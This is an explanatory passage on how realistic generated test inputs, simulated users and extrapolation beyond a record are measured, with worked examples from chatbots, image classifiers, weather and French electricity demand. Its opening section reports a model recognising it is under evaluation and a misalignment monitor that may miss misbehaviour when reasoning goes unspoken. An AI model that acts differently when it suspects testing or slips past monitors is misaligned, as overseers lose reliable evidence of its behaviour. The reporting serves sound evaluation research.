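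Evaluation awareness was much more common than in the earlier chat experiment. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the replay. OpenAI puts more weight on the head-to-head test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But that test measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can detect from outside, and Astra might notice more.

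OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This excludes only tasks in which the models wrote their suspicions down. Transformer, an AI news site, points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so its awareness may be higher than its written reasoning shows.

The same change could affect the flags, because OpenAI's monitor judges misalignment partly from the model's reasoning. The monitor might therefore miss some misbehaviour it used to detect, making Astra's improvement look larger than it is. This is less likely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says are usually obvious without the reasoning.

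Two outside organizations had similar difficulties when they tested Astra with invented scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used language models to simulate the tools in its tests, and Astra sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. Astra voiced suspicion much less often in OpenAI's replay than in Apollo's scenarios, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

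## Measuring whether generated inputs are realistic

Replayed conversations contain messages that real people wrote, so nobody has to ask whether people write like that. Anyone who generates inputs does have to ask, and "realistic" can then mean four different things:

- *validity*: each input could occur in use;
- *fidelity*: the set contains each kind of input in the right proportion;
- *coverage*: the set includes the full variety of real inputs;
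- *novelty*: the inputs are not copies of the record.

Suppose the shop from earlier sections now has a chatbot. Of the 1,000 customer messages in its record, 600 are about deliveries, 300 are about returns, 99 are complaints about the service and one is a report that a toaster caught fire. The table gives ratings for four possible test sets of 1,000 messages each.

| Test set | Validity | Fidelity | Coverage | Novelty |
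|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 250 new messages of each kind | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New messages: 600 on deliveries, 300 on returns, 100 complaints | Yes | Very nearly | No | Yes |
| New messages in the record's proportions, but the customers introduce themselves as shop staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The set without a fire is the most misleading, because its proportions are off by only one message in 1,000 but it never tests how the chatbot handles an emergency. The set with 250 messages of each kind would make a good stress test but would not be representative. Novelty matters most when the developer trained or tuned the system on the record, because the system may then do well on copied messages by having memorized them.

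(Papers on generators often use "fidelity" differently. In *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024), for example, it means the realism of individual samples, which is closer to validity here.)

### The usual measures

A common check is to train a classifier to tell real inputs from generated ones. If it does no better than guessing, the set passes. Let *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) be the shares of kind *c* among the real and generated inputs. The classifier receives one message, equally likely to come from either set, and sees only what kind it is. Its best strategy is to choose the set in which that kind is more common, which is right with probability

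½ Σ max(*P*(*c*), *Q*(*c*)).

For the set with 250 messages of each kind, this is ½(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 70%. For the set without a fire, it is ½(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.001), or 50.05%, which is almost the same as guessing, so the check misses rare gaps. It also gives a copy of the record the best possible score, exactly 50%. OpenAI's comparison of real and simulated coding runs used this check, with a language model as the classifier. A high score may also reflect a difference that doesn't affect the system under test. For example, if all the generated photographs have slightly smoother skies, a classifier can be right every time.

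Other measures calculate a distance between the two distributions. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from real to generated inputs is Σ *P*(*c*) ln[*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*)]. It is infinite if the generated set lacks any kind that the record contains, however rare, so researchers usually smooth the shares first. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no kinds in common. It is 0.14 for the set with equal numbers of each kind, but only 0.0003 for the set without a fire.

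A single distance also doesn't show what is wrong with the generated inputs. *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation* (2024) repeats a point from 2018 that two image generators can have the same Fréchet inception distance, the standard score for such generators, even if one makes better images and the other makes more varied ones.

Nearest-neighbour checks are meant to separate these faults. The builder draws a neighbourhood around each real input, reaching as far as its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. *Precision* is the share of generated inputs that fall in at least one neighbourhood, and *coverage* is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated input. The shop's daily sales were 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. With *k* = 1, each neighbourhood extends one unit to either side, because each value's nearest neighbour is one unit away. The phase-randomized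 surrogate from earlier had the values 9.19, 3.90, 2.90, 8.19, 2.90 and 3.90. All of them fall in some neighbourhood, so precision is 100%, even though a shop can't sell a fraction of a product. Coverage is five-sixths because only the neighbourhood of 5 is empty.

If the record also included one freak day with 100 sales, its nearest neighbour would be a day with 9 sales, so its neighbourhood would run from 9 to 191. A generated day with 150 sales would then count as precise, and the surrogate's 9.19 would count as covering the freak day. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed the coverage score and a replacement for precision that counts how many neighbourhoods each generated input falls in, which reduces the effect of a single outlier. But neighbourhoods are still widest where real examples are scarcest, so these checks are least strict for extreme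 inputs.

A builder can check how novel the generated inputs are by measuring how far each one is from the nearest training input, then doing the same for real inputs that weren't used in training and comparing the distances. Tsao and colleagues did this for storms.

For images and texts, all these distances depend on how a neural network converts the inputs into numbers. The 2020 paper found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, can give misleading distances when the inputs look very different from those photographs. In those cases, untrained networks with random weights worked better.

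People can judge whether a single input is realistic without formal metrics, but they can't tell from one input that the set lacks variety. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) shows webpages that GPT-5.5 made from one request. Each could pass as a competent design, but they look much alike.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Replaying a conversation tests only the system's next reply. Testing a whole conversation requires someone to answer each reply, so many developers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person talking to the system.

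*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users. The real data were 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, the public collection described in the last section. A language model summarized what each user wanted, and each simulator pursued the same goals in conversation with a fixed assistant. Another model described how the user in every conversation made requests, responded, gave background and expressed themselves. Mehri and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each.

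Two groups of real users with similar goals had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Chance alone would produce roughly 0.025 with this many conversations and clusters. For the simulators, the divergence ranged from 0.246 to 0.608 for coding and from 0.411 to 0.660 for writing. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated behaviour with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

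Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding. It reproduced the way people reject a solution and ask for another, but it seldom wrote the short, commanding messages that many people write. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely include.

The size of the gap depends on the description step. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations, all the simulators looked close to real users, because the real and simulated users discussed the same topics in similar words. Some of the gap may also come from the assistant. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer model, and people have less reason to be curt with an assistant that makes fewer mistakes.

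To reduce the gap, the paper chooses between two simulators at random for each conversation. The mixture's divergence can't exceed the average of the two simulators' divergences, but it is smaller than both only if the simulators err in different directions. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226, still eight times the gap between real users. Mixing two similar simulators, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 0.346, worse than Gemma alone at 0.297.

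### Training a model to be a user

Developers train most chatbots to be helpful, thorough and polite, which prepares them poorly to play a hurried customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to play the user. They gave it a summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and trained it to write the user's next message or end the conversation. They trained the model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations. It is fairly small, with eight billion parameters.

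UserLM-8b's opening messages looked much more human than those GPT-4o wrote when playing a user. Software for detecting AI-written text gave UserLM-8b's messages an average 80% probability of being human-written, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's and 90% for real users'. UserLM-8b was also far better at recognizing when a real user would have stopped.

Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, in conversation with simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They see the lower figure as more realistic, but nobody had real people do the same tasks. UserLM-8b passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it added demands far more often. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but an assistant can also fail because a small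 model simulates the user badly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared user simulators with people. In the study, 451 participants played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer service agent, and 31 simulators then played the customers in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. The simulators tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people, and almost none were short.

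The agent did worse with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble following complicated instructions, and note that it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 on their overall index of similarity to people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

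In the study by Mehri and colleagues, UserLM-8b had the smallest gap on writing tasks, so the two results seem to conflict. One possible reason, which Mehri and colleagues warn about, is that these tests used WildChat, the source of the model's training data. Another is that a simulator can improvise when it asks for a story but needs the right order number to return an order. A simulator's realism therefore depends on the task, and a good score on one task is weak evidence about another.

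Better instructions don't easily close the gap between simulated and real customers. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how the two differ, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Their human baseline is somewhat artificial, since the participants were acting out instructions and had no real flights at stake.

Simulated users can produce an accurate average success rate and still be unrealistic, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped 18 retail tasks by how often GPT-4o had completed them in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks it had never completed, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five runs (60%), it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since a task with a true success rate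 of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The average success rate over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so if bad luck had lowered the simulated rate to 60%, the real rate would have been higher than that.

### Restoring variety

If simulators keep making the same choices, a builder can take those choices away from them. Triaridis and colleagues do this in three steps:

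1. A language model compares small groups of real conversations and lists the ways in which users differ, such as whether they paste in error messages. It then labels every conversation in the sample with these attributes.
2. A program draws a combination of attributes at random, using their frequencies in the sample and how often they occur together.
3. The simulator plays a user with those attributes.

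If few real conversations match the attributes drawn so far, the program ignores the least informative of those attributes when drawing the next one. This lets it produce combinations that are not in the record, although each individual attribute is.

They drew the attributes from 600 coding conversations and tested the simulators on the 5,000 that Mehri and colleagues had used. Coverage here is the share of real behaviour clusters that contain at least one simulated user. The table shows results for the shorter of two attribute lists.

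| Simulator | Divergence, plain prompt | Divergence, sampled attributes | Coverage, plain prompt | Coverage, sampled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.532 | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.366 | 30% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.309 | 63% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 39% | 78% |

These improvements are much larger than those from mixing two simulators. Giving each simulated user an invented biography, a popular way of adding variety, hardly helped and often made things worse. The divergences aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier study, because the assistant and other details differ. GPT-5.4 scored 0.248 there with an ordinary prompt, and the newer GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be twice as far from human behaviour, as a direct comparison would suggest.

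### Generated images for testing classifiers

To be valid, a generated image must also still match its intended label, because the test checks the classifier's answer against that label. If a program distorts a handwritten 7 until people read it as a 1, a classifier that answers "1" is correct, but the test counts the answer as an error.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio, 2022) examines five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of these no longer matched their labels. The checks agreed with the assessors 78% of the time and were less reliable on more detailed images.

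Even a modest share of invalid images can account for most of the errors a test reports. Suppose 160 of 1,000 generated images are invalid, and the test counts the classifier as wrong on all of them and on 10% of the 840 valid ones. The test reports 244 errors, about two-thirds of which result from the generator producing invalid images.

Testers also need to decide which images are worth using. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced *surprise adequacy*, which scores how much a network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. Each neuron produces a number for every input, and the list of these numbers is the input's *activation trace*. One version of the score estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace and takes the negative natural logarithm of that density, so a density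 100 times lower raises the score by about 4.6.

The other version works only for classifiers. If the network labels a new picture "cat", the tester measures the distance *a* from its trace to the nearest training trace labelled "cat", then the distance *b* from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. The surprise is *a*/*b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 6, the surprise is 0.5. If *a* is 12 and *b* is still 6, the surprise is 2.

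Kim and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on more surprising images. But among artificially altered road scenes, the more surprising images were also harder for people to recognize. A high surprise score can therefore mean that an image is a difficult but fair test, or that it is barely recognizable as a road. Kim and colleagues recommend a test set that covers the whole range of surprise up to an upper limit. The limit is needed because some inputs, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier, would score high without being useful tests. They set the limit by hand, so the tester must still decide how far from the training data an input can be and still be realistic.

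The choice of neurons also matters. For one kind of attack on a digit classifier, scores from one layer of the network separated altered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Scores from another layer did worse than guessing, because the altered images scored as less surprising than the ordinary ones.

*MetaSel* (2025) includes a version of surprise adequacy that adjusts the distances for how much the traces normally vary in each direction. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines surprise adequacy with other measures in one program, partly because practitioners find the separate tools hard to run. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of choosing 50 to 200 inputs from a large unlabelled pool. Methods that choose a varied set estimated a model's accuracy best, even better than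 methods designed for that purpose. Picking the most surprising inputs produces a stress test rather than an estimate of accuracy.

Computing surprise requires the training data, which many testers don't have. Kim and Yoo (2025), in *DANDI*, replaced those data with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The resulting scores ranked inputs in much the same order as the originals, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 on two sets of photographs. As a check, they ran the generated pictures through the classifiers:

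| Images | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet food | 79.1% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet animals | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet everyday items | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 82.6% |

Kim and Yoo take the high accuracy as evidence that the pictures are valid, which is reasonable for their purpose. But if a developer used them as a representative test, the error rate on food would appear to be 8% instead of 21%. The generated pictures, like the polite simulated customers, are probably too typical of their kind.

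### Where the real examples run out

All of these measures compare generated inputs with real ones, but there are no real ones beyond the range of observed data. In early June 2021, a generator that produced a 49°C day in British Columbia would have failed most of them, though the province reached that temperature later that month. No recorded day there had been that hot, a classifier would have distinguished it from real days, and any surprise score would have been high. A 90°C day would have failed in the same way, so these measures can't distinguish unprecedented inputs from impossible ones.

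Physical constraints can expose some unrealistic inputs even beyond the range of observed data. They rule out a 90°C day, and they let a builder check, for example, whether the winds in a generated cyclone fit its pressure. They are much less useful for judging how often an event should occur, since the laws of physics allow many storms that will never form. Conversations also have a few hard constraints. An order number must exist in the shop's database, and a customer can't quote a reply that the assistant hasn't given. Software can easily check these constraints, but they don't determine how many customers are rude.

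Experts can judge things that no written rule covers, such as whether a nurse would phrase a question in a particular way. But their sense of what is plausible comes largely from the same past events as the observed data, and the real temperatures at Lytton shocked many of them. Their judgement is more useful when they can explain how an event would happen than when they only say whether it looks right. Even then, they are better at rejecting individual inputs than at judging how common each kind should be.

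Data from other places can extend the comparison if the same mechanism operates there. Weather models learned about strong cyclones from other oceans, but simulated users transfer less reliably between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues measured the average gap between an agent's success with simulated and real users across levels of difficulty. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who checked the simulator only with the first group would have expected little more than half the error found in the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India.

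Tests on withheld data are the most convincing substitute, because real examples can show that the generator is wrong. Researchers removed storms and cyclones from training data, and two of the studies above withheld something other than extremes. Naous and colleagues tested UserLM-8b on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely word fragments the model is choosing between at each step. It rose from 4.3 on unseen WildChat users to 7.4 on PRISM, so the model predicted PRISM users less well, but still far better than the other models they tried.

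Triaridis and colleagues generated weather reports for ten cities based on conditions in 2016 and compared them with held-out weather from 2017. Reports from a plain prompt covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred in 2017, and reports from their own method covered 68%. Sampling directly from the 2016 combinations covered 83%. Some of the missing 17% may be due to the limited number of reports or to mistakes in writing them, but a generator that reproduced 2016 perfectly would probably still have missed some of the combinations in 2017, an unremarkable year.

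Testing a generator on withheld data shows only how well it handles the size and kind of change that the builder chose to withhold. Withholding one year, then two, then five would show how quickly the generator gets worse further from its training data, which is more informative than a single score. The result would still apply only to changes no larger than those in the record.

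## When the future differs in kind from the record

A short argument shows why no method can settle what happens beyond the record by using the record alone:

1. The record comes only from some region *R* of possible inputs, and the system will also be used outside *R*.
2. Two processes can agree everywhere in *R* and differ outside it.
3. A method that uses only the record gives the same output whichever of the two processes is real.
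4. Therefore the method can't be right about both.

Suppose an ice cream kiosk has sales figures for days between 10°C and 30°C, and average sales on these days are twice the temperature. Here are two processes that fit:

| Temperature | 10°C | 20°C | 30°C | 35°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales keep rising | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| People stay indoors above 30°C | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

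A method that predicts 80 sales at 40°C is wrong by 60 if people stay indoors. A method that predicts 50 is wrong by 30 either way, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. Choosing the prediction at random doesn't help, because the average errors under the two processes still add up to at least 60.

This differs from sampling error, which shrinks as the record grows. A thousand more years of data from days below 30°C would leave the two processes just as far apart at 40°C. Any particular forecast could still be right. Sales may well keep rising, and the builder may have good reasons to think so, but those reasons have to come from outside the record.

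### What counts as outside the record

For the kiosk, *R* is the range from 10°C to 30°C. For inputs made of many numbers, the usual generalization is the *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the recorded inputs. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the data. If we plot each pair of consecutive days from the shop in earlier sections, the pair 5, 5 lies inside the hull and the pair 9, 8 lies outside it.

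*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that if the record is defined as the convex hull of past inputs, nearly every new high-dimensional input falls outside it. A looser test, which checks only whether each number in a new input lies between the lowest and highest recorded values, shows why. With 1,000 recorded inputs, a single number falls outside its range with probability 2/1,001. If an input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, the chance that at least one falls outside is 86%. The hull excludes even more inputs, because it also rules out unusual combinations of numbers that are each within range.

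For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite puts the threshold at about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* recorded points. With many fewer, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull, and with many more, it almost certainly lies inside. The threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. (The theorem describes a limit for large *d*, so these are rough figures.)

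Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, and one might hope that a trained network represents them more compactly. Balestriero and colleagues therefore took the 512 numbers that a standard image network computes for each picture, kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted the test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures:

| Pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
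|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Image classifiers do well on these test sets, so a system evidently won't always fail on inputs outside the hull. It may also fail on inputs inside the hull, because these can still be far from any observed data. If a kiosk had records only for freezing and very hot days, a 15°C day would be inside the hull but unlike any day in the record.

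Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that networks use far fewer dimensions than they have neurons. After compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer, Bonnasse-Gahot found most test inputs inside the hull. The two papers disagree about where the test inputs lie but agree that the hull is a poor guide to performance.

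One alternative is to measure how far outside an input lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes this distance as "significant yet limited" for image classification. Another is to use the *support*, the set of inputs that the process behind the record could have produced. Pfister and Bühlmann define extrapolation this way in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024). Their definition suits the argument above best, but they note that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate when inputs have many parts.

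The choice affects how we should read recent results on weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It measured how far each threshold lay beyond the local monthly record, in units of the record's normal year-to-year variation. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' error scores were 18–34% lower than ECMWF's at the old record and 55–62% lower two units beyond it.

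This is weak evidence that extrapolation improves with distance, because only 28 observations lay that far out and most of the gain came from assigning lower probabilities to extreme heat that didn't occur. On those 28 observations, three of the four models did worse than ECMWF's. Results for wind were more mixed. Because the AI models learned from weather all over the globe, they may have been well outside the local range but still inside *R*. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

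If we count the date as part of the input, every future input lies outside the record. We still use the record to predict next Tuesday's inputs because we assume the date itself makes little difference. How far beyond a record we can predict always depends on an assumption of this kind.

### What different assumptions buy

The second step of the argument needs two processes that are both possible. Each assumption about the process rules some of them out. For the kiosk at 40°C:

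| Assumption | Possible average sales |
|---|---|
| None | Anything from zero up |
| Sales change by at most 4 per degree | 20 to 100 |
| Sales never fall as it gets warmer | 60 or more |
| Both of these | 60 to 100 |
| Sales follow a straight line | 80 |

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) gives a general rule for how far apart two functions that agree on the record can be at a distance *δ* beyond it. The maximum gap is zero if both are linear, 2*Lδ* if neither can change by more than *L* per unit, and unlimited if we know only that both always rise. With *L* = 4 and *δ* = 10, 2*Lδ* is 80, the width of the range from 20 to 100.

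The limit of 4 sales per degree didn't come from the record, where the slope is always 2. To avoid inventing such a number, Pfister and Bühlmann suggest assuming that the slope outside the record is never more extreme than inside it. If the slope between 10°C and 30°C had varied from 1 to 3, with sales still at 60 on a 30°C day, this would give 70 to 90 sales at 40°C. The same assumption can also be applied to curvature. These bounds usefully widen with distance from the data, but they are wrong if people start staying indoors at 31°C.

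*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) instead assumes that a new input differs from some known input by an amount already seen in training, and its guarantees don't cover inputs that fail this condition. A 40°C day would meet it, since it is 10 degrees warmer than a recorded 30°C day and the record contains many pairs of days 10 degrees apart, but a 60°C day would not.

Known laws can help a model predict beyond its training data, though nobody has a comparable law for how a chatbot's users behave. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), networks that predicted how objects attract each other did badly on masses and distances outside their training data. They did better when their inputs included a term from the force law, mass times separation divided by distance cubed. Anyone can calculate this term from the masses and positions, so it adds no data, but with it the network only has to learn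 a linear relationship.

A record can refute some of these assumptions. A fall in sales between 28°C and 30°C would rule out the assumption that sales never fall. But a record without such a fall doesn't confirm that assumption for 40°C.

If a builder doesn't choose an assumption about what happens beyond the data, the software's default usually becomes the assumption. According to Shen and Meinshausen, methods based on decision trees typically hold the prediction constant beyond the data, which would mean about 60 sales at 40°C. A linear model continues the line to 80. Neural networks can fit the record almost perfectly and still predict almost anything beyond it, depending on factors like their random starting weights. Resampling also involves an assumption, because it gives any value beyond the record a probability of zero. Van Velthoven and colleagues rejected resampled past weather as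 a baseline for this reason.

### When scatter reveals what lies beyond the edge

Shen and Meinshausen's own method, *engression*, extends the reach of a record by using the scatter in it. Suppose the kiosk takes its temperatures from a weather station across town, and the temperature at the kiosk can be up to 3 degrees higher or lower. Sales depend on the temperature at the kiosk. The reasoning then goes like this:

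1. Median sales are 54 on days when the station reads 27°C and 60 when it reads 30°C.
2. The busiest 27°C days reach 60 sales, the same as a median 30°C day. The kiosk can therefore be 3 degrees warmer than the station.
3. On the busiest 30°C days, it must have been 33°C at the kiosk. If sales on those days reached 66, they were still rising at the old rate. If they reached only 61, the curve was already flattening.

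The record thus contains sales at 33°C although no reading exceeds 30°C. Sales are *g*(*X* + *η*), where *X* is the reading, *η* is noise and *g* is the curve. Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression recovers *g* up to the highest reading plus the largest value of the noise, provided that *g* always rises and the noise is symmetric and independent of the reading. More noise therefore lets engression recover *g* further beyond the highest reading. The proof also covers curved functions, but the example here uses a straight line to keep the arithmetic simple. Engression has to fit the whole distribution of sales at each reading, because the average alone doesn't contain the information needed to recover *g* beyond the highest reading.

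If sales at 33°C are 66, and we still assume that they never fall and rise by at most 4 per degree, the range at 40°C narrows from 60–100 to 66–94. This gain is modest, and it depends on where the noise enters. If the scatter came from coach parties arriving at random, sales would be *g*(*X*) + *η*, and we could learn nothing about sales at 33°C from a busy 30°C day. The two kinds of noise would look identical in this kiosk's record, but they would differ if *g* were curved, because errors in temperature cause more scatter where the curve is steep.

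Shen and Meinshausen trained engression to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the data with the lowest readings of the second pollutant. Its predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training data and then drifted moderately. Ordinary regression with the same network designs gave very different predictions from one training run to the next. Shen and Meinshausen also analyzed a simple case where the noise enters somewhere other than where engression assumes. Engression then extrapolates in roughly a straight line, which may be a sensible default but is wrong wherever the true curve bends.

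### Why reweighting can't fill an empty category

Sometimes a builder knows which kinds of input are coming but not how the system will perform on them. The standard remedy is to reweight the old results, as in importance sampling, multiplying each kind's results by its share of the new use divided by its share of the record.

Suppose a chatbot's record is 90% short questions, on which it fails 1% of the time, and 10% long documents, on which it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.9%. If future use will be split evenly between the two, each short question in the record gets a weight of 0.56 and each long document a weight of 5, and the forecast failure rate is 5.5%. This forecast is valid as long as the chatbot keeps failing at the same rate on each kind of input.

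Now suppose the chatbot gains access to users' calendars:

| Kind of request | Share of record | Failure rate | Share of new use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 90% | 1% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Long documents | 10% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Calendar requests | 0% | Unknown | 20% | 20% ÷ 0 |

The first two rows contribute 0.4 and 4 percentage points. The calendar requests could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the failure rate lies between 4.4% and 24.4%, and more data of the old kinds won't narrow that range. Reweighting requires every kind of input in the new use to occur in the record too (the *overlap condition*), as *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) states.

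The problem of huge weights returns when the condition is barely met. If only one of 1,000 recorded conversations were a calendar request, its weight would be 200. The forecast would be 24.4% if the chatbot had failed in that conversation and 4.4% if it hadn't.

Software may hide the problem by dropping the empty category and rescaling the rest, which here gives 5.5%. That figure is correct for the other four-fifths of use. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such trimming typically changes the population being studied, which doesn't help when the unsupported cases are the ones we want to know about. The WildChat forecasts had a similar weakness on tool-based work.

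*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a method cannot, in general, learn from the new inputs without knowing the right answers for them. In a simplified version of one of the paper's constructions, the possible inputs are numbered points along a line. The record contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled "harmless". The new inputs are all even-numbered, and the learner sees them without labels.

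The even-numbered points might all be harmless or all be harmful. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier labels each of these points correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and one of them must be at least 50%. This holds for every learner and any amount of data. It holds even though the old and new inputs are spread almost identically along the line and the rule that links inputs to labels never changes, which is the assumption most work on this problem relies on.

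The construction is artificial because every new point sits between two known ones, and in practice we would expect it to share its neighbours' label. That expectation is itself an assumption, and the theorem shows that adaptation needs one. It does not show that adaptation usually fails.

Reweighting can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data and the same new inputs. Reweighting reduces the error from nearly 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from nearly zero to nearly 100% in the other. Distinguishing the two tasks requires some labels from the new domain.

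### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a well-measured example of what happens to a system in use when conditions move outside its historical record. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with models that add up separate effects of the weekday, the time of year, the temperature and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such models normally have an average error of around 1%, but that the error was around 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown and experts had to correct the forecasts.

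Obst and colleagues at EDF trained a model of this type on half-hourly demand from January 2012 to August 2019 and followed it through the spring. Demand fell sharply when businesses closed. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) later put the drop at 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. The daily pattern also changed, and Tuesdays came to look much like Saturdays. The weather and the calendar were still ordinary, so a check on those inputs would have found nothing wrong. The combination of spring working days and such low demand was unprecedented.

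The table gives the average percentage error of several forecasts:

| Forecast | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Model updated continually, with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Ordinary model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
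| Weighted combination, without the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted combination, with the Saturday forecast | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The ordinary model kept predicting too much demand, and its error more than tripled. The most effective fix for a single model was to keep updating it with new French data, but those data became available only after the lockdown began.

The French record had no data from a lockdown, but Italy had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues measured how the Italian lockdown changed a similar model, scaled that change, and applied it to the French model. Over the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the ordinary model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the adjusted forecasts were about twice as bad as the ordinary model's.

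Resampling the French record in 2019 would probably not have revealed the problem. Resampling whole weeks would not have produced a month of working days that looked like Saturdays unless the record contained something similar, such as a long holiday. Drawing single days at random would produce five Saturdays in a row about once in 17,000 tries, and a month of them essentially never.

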